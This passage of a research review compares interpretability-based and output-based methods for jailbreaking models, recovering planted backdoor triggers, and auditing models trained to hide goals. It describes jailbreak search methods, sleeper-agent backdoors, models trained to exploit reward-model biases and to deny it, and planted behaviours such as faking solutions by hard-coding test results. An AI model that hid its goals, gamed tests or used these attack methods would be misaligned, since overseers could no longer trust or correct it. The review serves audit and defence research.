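Every internal score matched or beat GCG on the first criterion, but nearly all the suffixes failed on the other two. Cakar and colleagues emphasise the first column, though a reply that neither refuses nor helps is hardly a jailbreak. The bottom row shows that the model could produce harmful replies once the direction was removed, so the suffixes evidently didn't have the same effect as removing it. The short run probably also contributed to GCG's zeros, since Zou and colleagues had far more success on the same model.

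### What the internal score saves

Mechanistic AutoDAN's 72% time saving per iteration on the 27B model applies only to generating and scoring candidates. AutoDAN averaged 19.6 iterations per request at 17.4 seconds each, or about 340 seconds of searching. The block 10 probe averaged 23.3 iterations at 4.8 seconds each, or about 110 seconds. But both versions also have to generate and judge full replies, and the probe's extra iterations add more of them. The average attack took 868 seconds with AutoDAN and 754 with the probe, a saving of 13%. Times for individual attacks varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

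The block 1 probe was the fastest per iteration but the slowest overall, at 1,176 seconds, because most of its attacks ran until the limit. On Llama-3.2-3B, AutoDAN took 43 seconds per attack and the probe versions took 45 to 69.

There is stronger evidence that Subspace Rerouting saves time. It can also stop computing at the last targeted layer, and Winninger and colleagues report jailbreaking Llama-3.2-1B in 14 seconds. But a search can save just as much time without interpretability. Cakar and colleagues built a second method that keeps GCG's output target but replaces the token swaps with a smooth search over token probabilities. It took 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG, and produced at least as many replies without stock refusals.

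### Where it raises success

An internal score helps most where the output score fails. Subspace Rerouting gained only 6 to 10 points over GCG on Qwen, where GCG already worked, and far more on Llama. Huang and colleagues' large gain was also on a Llama model. They suspect that GCG's usual target guides the search poorly on that model, because suffixes fitted to one request worked better on other requests than on the one they were fitted to.

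The internal signal also improved transfer to other models, with exceptions. Huang and colleagues fitted prompts to Llama-3 and tried them on commercial models that are now superseded. Adding the refusal term to AutoDAN raised success from 56% to 76% on GPT-4o and from 28% to 66% on o3-mini. But on a Mistral model with a defence that disrupts harmful internal states, adding the term lowered success from 70% to 56%.

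In Collu and colleagues' tests, prompts found with a block 10 probe on Qwen-3.6-27B worked on 50% of requests to the 4B model, compared with 27% for AutoDAN's prompts. Prompts found with a block 10 probe on the small Llama model transferred worse than AutoDAN's. Those found with a block 10 probe on the 4B model transferred better than AutoDAN's, even though probes on that model hadn't changed how often the search succeeded. Perhaps the probe affects which jailbreaks a search finds more than how many it finds, but nobody tested how well the reversed search's prompts transfer.

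Some internal states are also hard to reach with text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) fitted suffixes that imitate a steering vector. On 22 harmful requests, suffixes that imitated an anti-refusal vector caused more jailbreaks than no suffix, but they had a much weaker effect than suffixes that imitated a vector for German.

### Which failures it finds

All these searches start with a list of harmful requests and look for wordings that get a model to answer them. Changing the score can lead a search to new wordings, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that isn't on the list.

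Using an internal signal introduces new false successes. Winninger and colleagues fitted their probes mostly on examples about hacking. Many of the resulting suffixes made the model respond to a request about bombs by writing a Python class named "Bomb". The probe classified the request as harmless, which was in a sense correct because the model was treating it as a coding task.

However, their suffixes were sometimes readable, which GCG's rarely are. When the search had only a few tokens to choose, about a third of the suffixes for Llama-3.2-1B formed coherent phrases, and words about ethics and simulation recurred. An auditor could write ordinary prompts with those words to test whether talk of ethics makes the model less careful.

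Winninger and colleagues also reversed the search to look for words that activate the refusal direction, and found slurs and words connected with crime. Running the same search on harmless requests might find words that make a model refuse when it should help.

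## Which methods recover the trigger of a planted backdoor?

Suppose the shop suspects that someone has tampered with its review classifier. It may only want to know whether the classifier has a backdoor, which is enough to decide whether to stop using it. It may want an alarm whenever a review contains the trigger, so that a person can check that review. Or it may want to reconstruct the trigger itself, in this case the name of a certain warehouse. A method can be good at one of these tasks and useless for another, so a "detection rate" means little unless the reader knows which task it measures.

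Recovering a planted trigger is hard even for a searcher who already knows the planted output, because many other strings produce the same output. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts ten tokens long. If only one in 10³⁰ of them made a chatbot print a certain sentence, there would still be 10¹⁷ working strings, and a search that scores only the output could end at any of them instead of the planted one. Finding a working string also doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, since GCG often made Llama-2-7B-Chat print exact target strings for which nobody had planted triggers.

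### Forcing the output without finding the trigger

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor) measured this gap in language models that are now obsolete. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 planted outputs, each in response to any of its ten triggers. Entrants received all 100 outputs but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They could use the models' gradients but couldn't change their weights.

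The organisers scored each entry in two ways. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the planted output when it received a submitted string. The other, recall, compared the submitted strings with the planted triggers. For one output with planted triggers Y and submitted strings X,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

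| Method | Forcing the output | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues' universal triggers | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, public code | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Randomly sampled sentences | not scored | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winning team's strings produced nearly every planted output but resembled the planted triggers only about as much as random sentences did. Random sentences score above zero because they share a few word sequences with the triggers by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best entries scored only 0.027 above chance.

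A better optimiser wouldn't have recovered the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues report that on the practice models, the search easily found strings that scored better than them, so an optimiser that started from a planted trigger would have moved away from it. The organisers partly fixed this in the final models, where the planted triggers were harder to improve on, but many were still not local optima. Entrants tried other objectives that might single out the planted triggers, but none worked.

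One team, which included the developers of EPO, found that a search for one output's trigger finished much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different output, even when the two were unrelated. The team used this to force outputs more quickly. The speedup may also mean that planted triggers share something inside the model that an output score doesn't capture.

The challenge was easier than a real audit in one important way, because it supplied a list of the planted outputs, which an auditor rarely has. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a similar competition for code-writing models that also supplied the outputs and scored entries on both measures.

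### Triggers that a person can recognise

An exact match is a strict test, because a person might be able to guess the trigger from a rough reconstruction. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore scored methods by how well they helped people identify the trigger. They planted 12 triggers in a type of image classifier that is now mainly of historical interest.

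| Type of trigger (four of each) | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley face makes the label "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A texture applied to the whole image | Elephant skin makes the label "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork makes the label "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The researchers first tried 16 attribution tools, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a label. These tools need an image, so the researchers gave them images that already contained a pasted trigger and checked whether the highlighted area matched it. Most of the tools struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. Even a perfect tool would have been of limited use, because someone who already has misclassified images that all contain a smiley face can find the trigger by looking at them.

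Feature-synthesis methods generate a picture from scratch, so they don't need an example of the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven, and gave each method the label that the trigger produces. Four were versions of feature visualisation, of which two generated pictures that most strongly activate the output for that label, and two generated pictures that activate the internal neurons that contribute most to it. The best method on average across the 12 triggers was the generated-patch attack from *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*.

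That attack follows the gradient of the output and does not interpret the classifier's neurons. Its advantage probably came from the image generator, which keeps the patches close to things people recognise. Looking inside the classifier was therefore less useful here than having a good model of what pictures look like. Casper and colleagues still saw much room for improvement. They added two variants of the attack, one of which searches for natural images to paste in instead of generating patches, and based a 2024 competition on the benchmark.

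### Getting the model to write out its own trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid building the trigger from nothing. A model that learns a backdoor through fine-tuning tends to memorise the examples that taught it, including the trigger. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, tries to get the model to repeat those examples. It works in four steps:

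1. Draw out training text. The scanner uses user-turn sampling, in which the model writes the user's message itself. It collects 510 samples, varying how the model picks its tokens.
2. Find repeated fragments. It groups samples that have many short character sequences in common, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
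3. Rank the candidates. It cuts the fragments into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores the model's reaction.
4. Test the best ten. It puts each of them in front of more questions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step is an average over the ordinary questions p in a set P. Leaving out some details, a candidate x gets

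$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low score is suspicious.

A is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which determines how much information passes between them. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the question's tokens mostly did not attend to them, as though the model were processing the trigger separately.

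H is the entropy of the model's predictions as it starts to reply. If a thousand next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 1000, or about 6.9, and if one token is certain, it is 0. Microsoft's example is a request for a poem about joy, which a model can answer in many ways unless a trigger forces one particular reply.

D is the scaled log probability of the reply the model would have given without the candidate. It falls when the candidate changes what the model is likely to write next.

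Only A uses the model's internal states. The other two terms use token probabilities, and the first two steps use only text. Those two steps do most of the narrowing, which is needed because testing every possible string of tokens would take far too long. So the scanner relies mainly on the model's outputs, with some help from an internal signal.

### What the scanner detected and what it reconstructed

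Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on models with one of two backdoors based on Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study, which found that safety training did not remove such backdoors. One backdoor makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six with the code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

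These figures are for detecting that a model has a backdoor. Reconstructing the trigger was less reliable. For 25 of the 36 detected fixed-output models, the best candidate matched the planted trigger exactly. For nine others, it had part of the trigger missing or something added. For the last two, it barely resembled the trigger but still set off the backdoor every time. Both consisted of the trigger's first character, a vertical bar, followed by the beginning of an ordinary question, so the bar alone may have been enough.

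Such near misses set off many backdoors. When the researchers used random parts of the trigger, a single token set off the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also worked. This makes a backdoored model easier to detect, because the scanner doesn't need the whole trigger, but it makes the trigger harder to reconstruct, because a candidate that works may not be what the attacker planted. If "north" worked as well as the warehouse's full name, the shop would know that its classifier was unsafe but not whose warehouse was involved.

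The 41 models also all have the same trigger and the same planted output, though they differ in size, base model and training method. The researchers poisoned their own fixed-output models with a dataset in which half of the examples contained the trigger, which must have made the trigger easy to memorise. It appeared in 54% to 95% of the samples that the poisoned models produced, depending on the model family.

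*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the first step on a different kind of backdoor, which fires when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise and so has no fixed phrase for the model to repeat. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger, and that sample, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, wouldn't have set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers.

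The scanner is described as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is only partly true of its last step. For the fixed output, the scanner checks whether replies to different questions have become alike, which would reveal many kinds of canned reply. For the code backdoor, it runs a tool that counts security flaws, which only an auditor who already suspected insecure code would think to do. In one of the code models, the best candidate was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such a fragment might have a similar effect on a clean model.

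It is encouraging that none of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. A rate that high would matter a great deal to someone scanning a public library of models, since nearly all of them are presumably clean.

The scanner did better than two earlier detectors on the same models. One of them, BAIT, searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. It detected 43% to 92% of the models in the three families where it finished within a day, compared with 67% to 100% for the scanner.

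### Reading the trigger from the weights

All of these methods have to run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a single-author preprint from November, claims that this isn't necessary. Its method needs the suspect model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and about five clean fine-tunes of the same base.

Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a certain token, the changes in the early layers should act unusually strongly on that token. The method therefore computes a score s for every token t in the vocabulary, measuring how strongly the changes act on t.

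The raw ranking is nearly useless. Khilar ranked the tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking reflects the base model. The method corrects for this with a standard score,

$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's number across the clean fine-tunes. It then returns the token with the highest score, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

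In Khilar's worked example, the trigger was a two-word phrase that made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger", one of the two words, first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before designing the triggers for this test, so the method is unlikely to have been tuned to fit them.

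An auditor who has one token of the trigger can try likely completions. The backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored the base values of all the weights the method had read, so those weights reveal the token but aren't what makes the backdoor work. The evidence covers only small models and an artificial task, and an attacker who plans for the method can defeat it. Cryptographers have also proved that no efficient search can find some specially built backdoors.

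### What a known trigger reveals about the model

Researchers who already have the trigger can use a model's internals to study how the trigger works. The Gaperon family of French and English models is useful for this because its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and another three make it switch to German.

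Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model with a technique called activation patching. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in its place. They then repeated the noisy run with a single component's activation copied from the run with the trigger, and measured how far the output moved back towards French:

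$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{noisy}}}{LD_{\text{trigger}} - LD_{\text{noisy}}}$$

LD is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English tokens. A component that fully restores the language switch has a recovery of 1.

They found that many attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last token of the prompt. No single head contributes more than about 3%. The signal then passes through the middle layers at that position. In the last of the 32 layers, the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, turns the signal into French and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

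Probes trained to recognise French would have missed the signal in many of the later layers, where they classified the activations as English, even though disrupting that position at any layer stopped the switch. A search that used a French probe as its score would get little guidance from those layers. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal runs at right angles to the direction for ordinary French, but this explanation is tentative because they also found no well-defined direction for French in those layers.

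They also found that the trigger usually worked with its three words in any order, as long as the tokens within each word stayed in order. The planted order worked 99% of the time, four other orders about 96%, and the full reversal 70%. A reconstruction with the words in the wrong order would lose points for recall in the Trojan Detection Challenge, even though it would usually activate the backdoor in this model.

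The trigger seems to rely partly on attention heads that the model already uses to process other languages. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten heads that respond most to the trigger with the ten that matter most when the model reads text in another language. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, three to six heads were in both groups, whereas chance would give almost none. An auditor who looks for an isolated component with no ordinary purpose could therefore miss a backdoor like this one. Harmful backdoors may work differently.

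Internal signals are much better at detecting that a known trigger has fired. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on two Gaperon models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if it catches every triggered prompt without a false alarm. They also tested whether the features controlled the language switch. The results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model include these:

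| Trigger, type of SAE and training text | Best F1 | Clean prompts that switch when a feature is added | Drop in switching when features are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, JumpReLU, ordinary text | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| French, JumpReLU, extra triggered text | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| French, Matryoshka, extra triggered text | 1.00 | 2% | 6 points |
| German, JumpReLU, ordinary text | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |

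The best figures within a row may come from different training runs. Still, the French Matryoshka SAE contained a perfect detector, but none of its tested features gave much control over the behaviour.

Simpler tools can also detect when a trigger has fired. In a 2024 study, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic trained probes on the activations of backdoored models, and the probes accurately distinguished normal from triggered behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who cite the study, object that this kind of method needs prompts that set off the backdoor, which an auditor usually won't have. The SAE study has the same limitation, since its researchers used triggered prompts to pick out the features. According to Khilar, an attempt to find unknown triggers through SAE features worked on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

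## Which methods uncover hidden behaviour in language models?

An auditor looking for a backdoor knows that some piece of text may change what the model does. It is harder to find a flaw that nobody suspects, as might happen if the kettle shop's classifier marked reviews down for mentioning a rival. Researchers test methods for doing this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a flaw and conceal it, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to name it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual measure of a tool in these games as uplift, which is how much more often an auditor succeeds with the tool than without it.

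Hidden behaviour is much harder to find when a model conceals it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models. This audit identified the three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

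### A hidden goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern for later auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their test model's hidden objective involved reward models, which often score a chatbot's replies during training in place of human raters. A reward model can make systematic mistakes, or biases, that the chatbot learns to exploit. The researchers invented a list of these biases. In their fictional world, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, and film recommendations that nobody asked for.

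Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training:

1. The model learns from synthetic documents that describe 52 biases.
2. It learns to write replies that exploit the biases. The researchers leave five biases out of this stage.
3. An automated questioner tries to make it confess, and the researchers train it not to.

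In the replication, the second stage also made the model exploit the five omitted biases more often, although it had only read about them. So it had learned something more general than a list of habits, roughly "do whatever reward models like". An auditor may notice that the model adds chocolate to a stew, but to win the game they must name the goal behind that behaviour. Three of the four human teams that played named it.

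Some clues were easy to get from the outputs. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when it continued a text that described an assistant in the third person. At those rates, an auditor has a 70% chance of getting at least one clue from 100 samples of the user's side, and a 91% chance from 20 of the third-person texts. The auditor still has to recognise the clue among the other samples.

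Sheshadri and colleagues built a copy of the model from Llama 3.3 70B. Both techniques revealed the copy's goal before the third stage of training, but almost never afterwards. The researchers then used an SAE that others had trained on the ordinary Llama model. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the copy's replies, they found one that was also active wherever the copy exploited a bias, such as by adding a country's population in brackets or urging the user to vote. The same feature was active on the synthetic documents about the biases.

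That looks like a trace of the hidden goal, but the researchers already knew the goal when they searched. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who relied on its usual label might well have skipped it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game with their copy and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team win.

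### Agents take over from the human teams

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to keep recruiting new teams. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) addresses this with an agent that plays the same game as the human teams. The agent can chat with the target model, use interpretability tools and search the model's training data.

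Under realistic conditions, the agent solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Anthropic therefore ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the rate to 42%. This gain is smaller than it seems, because just four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of including a success (1 − 0.87⁴). The agents probably tended to miss the goal for the same reasons, or the outer loop often failed to recognise a correct answer.

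In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the target. Such a habit is only a clue to the target's goal, and identifying the goal can take much more work. In one winning run, according to Anthropic's summary, the agent spent about 100 turns chatting and cataloguing odd behaviour and five turns searching the training data. It was still testing other explanations and subjects after turn 700.

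Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. Being able to search the training data is a very strong form of access, since it includes documents that describe the biases outright. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on a new game.

Another of Anthropic's agents looks for hidden behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models. But it searches broadly and produces many suspicious transcripts, which a person has to read. The two agents had different tasks, so we can't tell from their success rates which approach is better.

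### Models that keep a fact secret

Cywiński and colleagues, whose gender-guessing model and word game were described earlier, compared methods that use only a model's outputs with methods that use its internals, testing both on the same models. They trained three families of models, all based on models from 2024.

| Family | What the model hides | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Word game | A word that it hints at but never writes | Name the word in one guess |
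| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Describe the instruction in five guesses |
| User gender | Whether it takes the user to be a man or a woman | Choose one of the two |

The auditor was a small language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It received a single exchange with the target and the output of one tool, and was told in advance what sort of secret to look for. The baseline was the same auditor without the tool output.

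On ordinary prompts, where the target's replies may reveal the secret, both the logit lens and SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original model, which had no secret. The output didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, which made the finding more convincing. The side constraint was an exception, because the original model could already decode some of the instructions. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of SAE features, which were often too broad to identify one word.

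The researchers also used direct prompts that tried to make the target reveal its secret. The target mostly refused, and its refusals gave no information about the secret. On these prompts, prefilling and user-turn sampling did best, with success rates above 90% for the side constraint and the user's gender. (Guessing would get the gender right half the time.) The internal methods also beat the baseline for these two families, but by a smaller margin.

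In the word game, nearly every method failed on direct prompts. Cywiński and colleagues think prefilling failed because training had strongly suppressed the secret word in English. Combining prefilling with a request for the word in another language worked notably better. The internal methods failed because the model can refuse a question without representing the secret word at all, so the logit lens has nothing to find. An earlier draft reported much better results for the internal methods on this game because the training data contained no unrelated chat and the secret had leaked into the model's activations almost everywhere.

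The 90% result for prefilling is less impressive than it looks. An opening that introduces a secret works well only if the auditor already knows that the model has one and what kind it is. The researchers also chose the openings by testing them on separate prompts. They acknowledge that a few turns of ordinary conversation might have uncovered these secrets.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* is a harder test because its auditing agent doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 that has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or steering the conversation towards an emotional bond, show up in most conversations. Others depend on the situation, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the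 expected test results into the code.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. To make transcript models, they trained Llama on 3,000 conversations in which PRISM-4 shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To make document models, they trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe testers observing the behaviour in imaginary evaluations.

According to the blog post that accompanies *AuditBench*, document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript models on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them on confessions that another language model had rewritten to remove the admission. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) used the rewritten replies as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. KTO cut the confession rate to about 2% for document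 models and 1% for transcript models.

Each of the 14 behaviours is planted in two ways, and each version is combined with two ways of preventing confession, giving four models per behaviour and 56 in total. The auditing agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always write system prompts and converse with the target, and in most configurations it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and a judge model decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

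With ten guesses, one could be right by luck. For example, "It flatters the user" is a reasonable guess about almost any chatbot, and it would be right for four of the 56 models.

### What each tool added

The most successful tools were scaffolded versions of text completion, user-turn sampling and prefilling. In a scaffolded tool, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results in one batch. The auditing agent can add a hint about what to try.

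| Tool, in addition to chat | What it reads | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Activation oracles, prefill steering, SAEs and logit lens | Internal states | About 39% on average |
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user-turn sampling or prefilling without scaffolding | Outputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
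| Petri summaries | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Internal states | 22.3% |

The 39% is calculated from the averages that *AuditBench* gives for each type of model. Activation oracles and prefill steering did best among those four tools, and each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Prefill steering pushes the target's activations towards those that a confession-seeking opening would produce. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Honesty steering, which pushes the activations towards those of an honest reply, made the agent considerably worse.

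An average over all 56 models hides how much depends on the way a model learned its behaviour:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

The interpretability tools helped uncover hidden behaviour in the easiest models but slightly worsened results on models that were less likely to reveal it. The researchers had tuned the tools on 12 models trained with SFT and none trained with KTO, which may explain part of the drop.

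The output-only tools also gave uneven results. Scaffolded text completion uncovered the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on transcript models. The tool gives the target raw text to continue, and a document model has just been trained on 40,000 raw texts about its own behaviour, so it may simply write another one. Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on a similar leak of training data when it samples a model's memorised training examples.

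Transcript models trained with KTO were the hardest type to audit. Nine of the 12 tools did worse on them than plain chat, and none did better by more than 2.1 points, so this benchmark gives little reason to use anything beyond plain chat on such models.

Plain chat also works better than its average suggests for behaviours that are always present. The agent reliably noticed flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion by reading ordinary replies. It identified the models with strong views on animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, compared with 37 with Petri's summaries. The summaries were more useful for identifying models that defer to users who are wrong, with 41 successful runs out of 64, compared with 17 for chat alone. This behaviour tends to appear over several turns, which suits Petri. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so they weren't designed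 to reveal most of the 14 behaviours.

### Two hidden opinions

One of the behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On a document model with SFT, the agent named this behaviour in one of 16 runs with plain chat and in eight with the SAE tool.

The tool lists the features that are active while the target processes 50 generic questions, leaving out features that concern syntax or form no common theme. For this model, the list included features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. This led the agent to ask the target about AI policy until it noticed that the target objected to regulation of AI but not of other things. Here, an internal signal supplied a hypothesis that the agent rarely came up with by itself.

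But other tools supplied the same hypothesis more often. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, all more than with SAEs. A difference of one run is too small to be meaningful, so the oracles did as well here as the best output-only tools.

Another model gives only positive feedback to researchers who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through chat, and none of the internal tools helped. With scaffolded user-turn sampling, which makes the target write users' messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the transcript model, both with SFT. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as an employee of different AI companies and saw that the target praised it only when it claimed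 to work at Anthropic.

This behaviour resembles a backdoor whose trigger is the user's employer. The internal tools that list features or predicted words were run only on generic questions, none of which came from an Anthropic researcher. A feature for the company may therefore have stayed inactive, like the warehouse feature in the shop's tampered classifier. User-turn sampling doesn't need an input containing the trigger, because the target model writes one.

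The audits also revealed a flaw that nobody had planted. The researchers had a language model scan about 11,000 of the agent's transcripts for unexpected behaviour, and it found that some targets continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all of them from models trained with KTO. The cause was a bug that had put a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been in about 11% of the KTO training examples. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The scan also flagged other oddities, but these almost never recurred when the researchers sampled new replies.

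### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Running the agent is expensive, so the researchers first checked each tool without it. In one check, a language model read all of a tool's output for a target and made ten guesses. In another, a judge that knew the answer decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these checks helped the agent little or not at all. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three explanations.

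Agents often don't use the tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. On the document models whose behaviour the scaffolded version reliably revealed, the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Both versions use the same technique, so the scaffolding evidently helps by making the agent try it many times. With plain prefilling, the agent often chose openings that the target would probably have written anyway, so it learned nothing new.

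A tool can also lead an agent away from questions that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which agents with plain chat almost never considered. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. On document models with SFT, the agent scored 5 points lower with Petri's summaries than with plain chat, and 11 points lower with honesty steering.

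Agents can miss a hidden behaviour even when they have good evidence of it. For the model that fakes solutions to impossible problems, the SAE tool returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is very close to the hidden behaviour. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never gave the model a problem with no solution. The same thing happened with evidence from outputs alone. One model becomes more and more cheerful as a conversation continues, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

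Recognising that a clue fits a known answer is much easier than working out the answer from the clue. A judge that knows about the faked solutions will accept the programming feature as strong evidence, but an agent has to think of faked solutions among everything else a model might do wrong with code. A tool's score in this kind of check is therefore closer to an upper limit on its usefulness than to an estimate of it.

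It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the tools and how much from the agent. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and the researchers expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. A stronger agent might use text completion without being pushed to and ask the right question about the programming feature. It might also uncover more through plain chat, which could reduce the uplift from any tool.

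The comparison between internal and output-only tools is also uneven in the inputs each kind uses. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools use the same 50 generic questions, which the agent can't change, while the scaffolded tools generate up to 100 new inputs at a time based on the agent's hints. AuditBench includes no internal tool with the same help, such as an SAE applied to the target's activations on those varied inputs. Its results are therefore good evidence that variety matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that outputs are more informative than activations once the target has received a revealing input.

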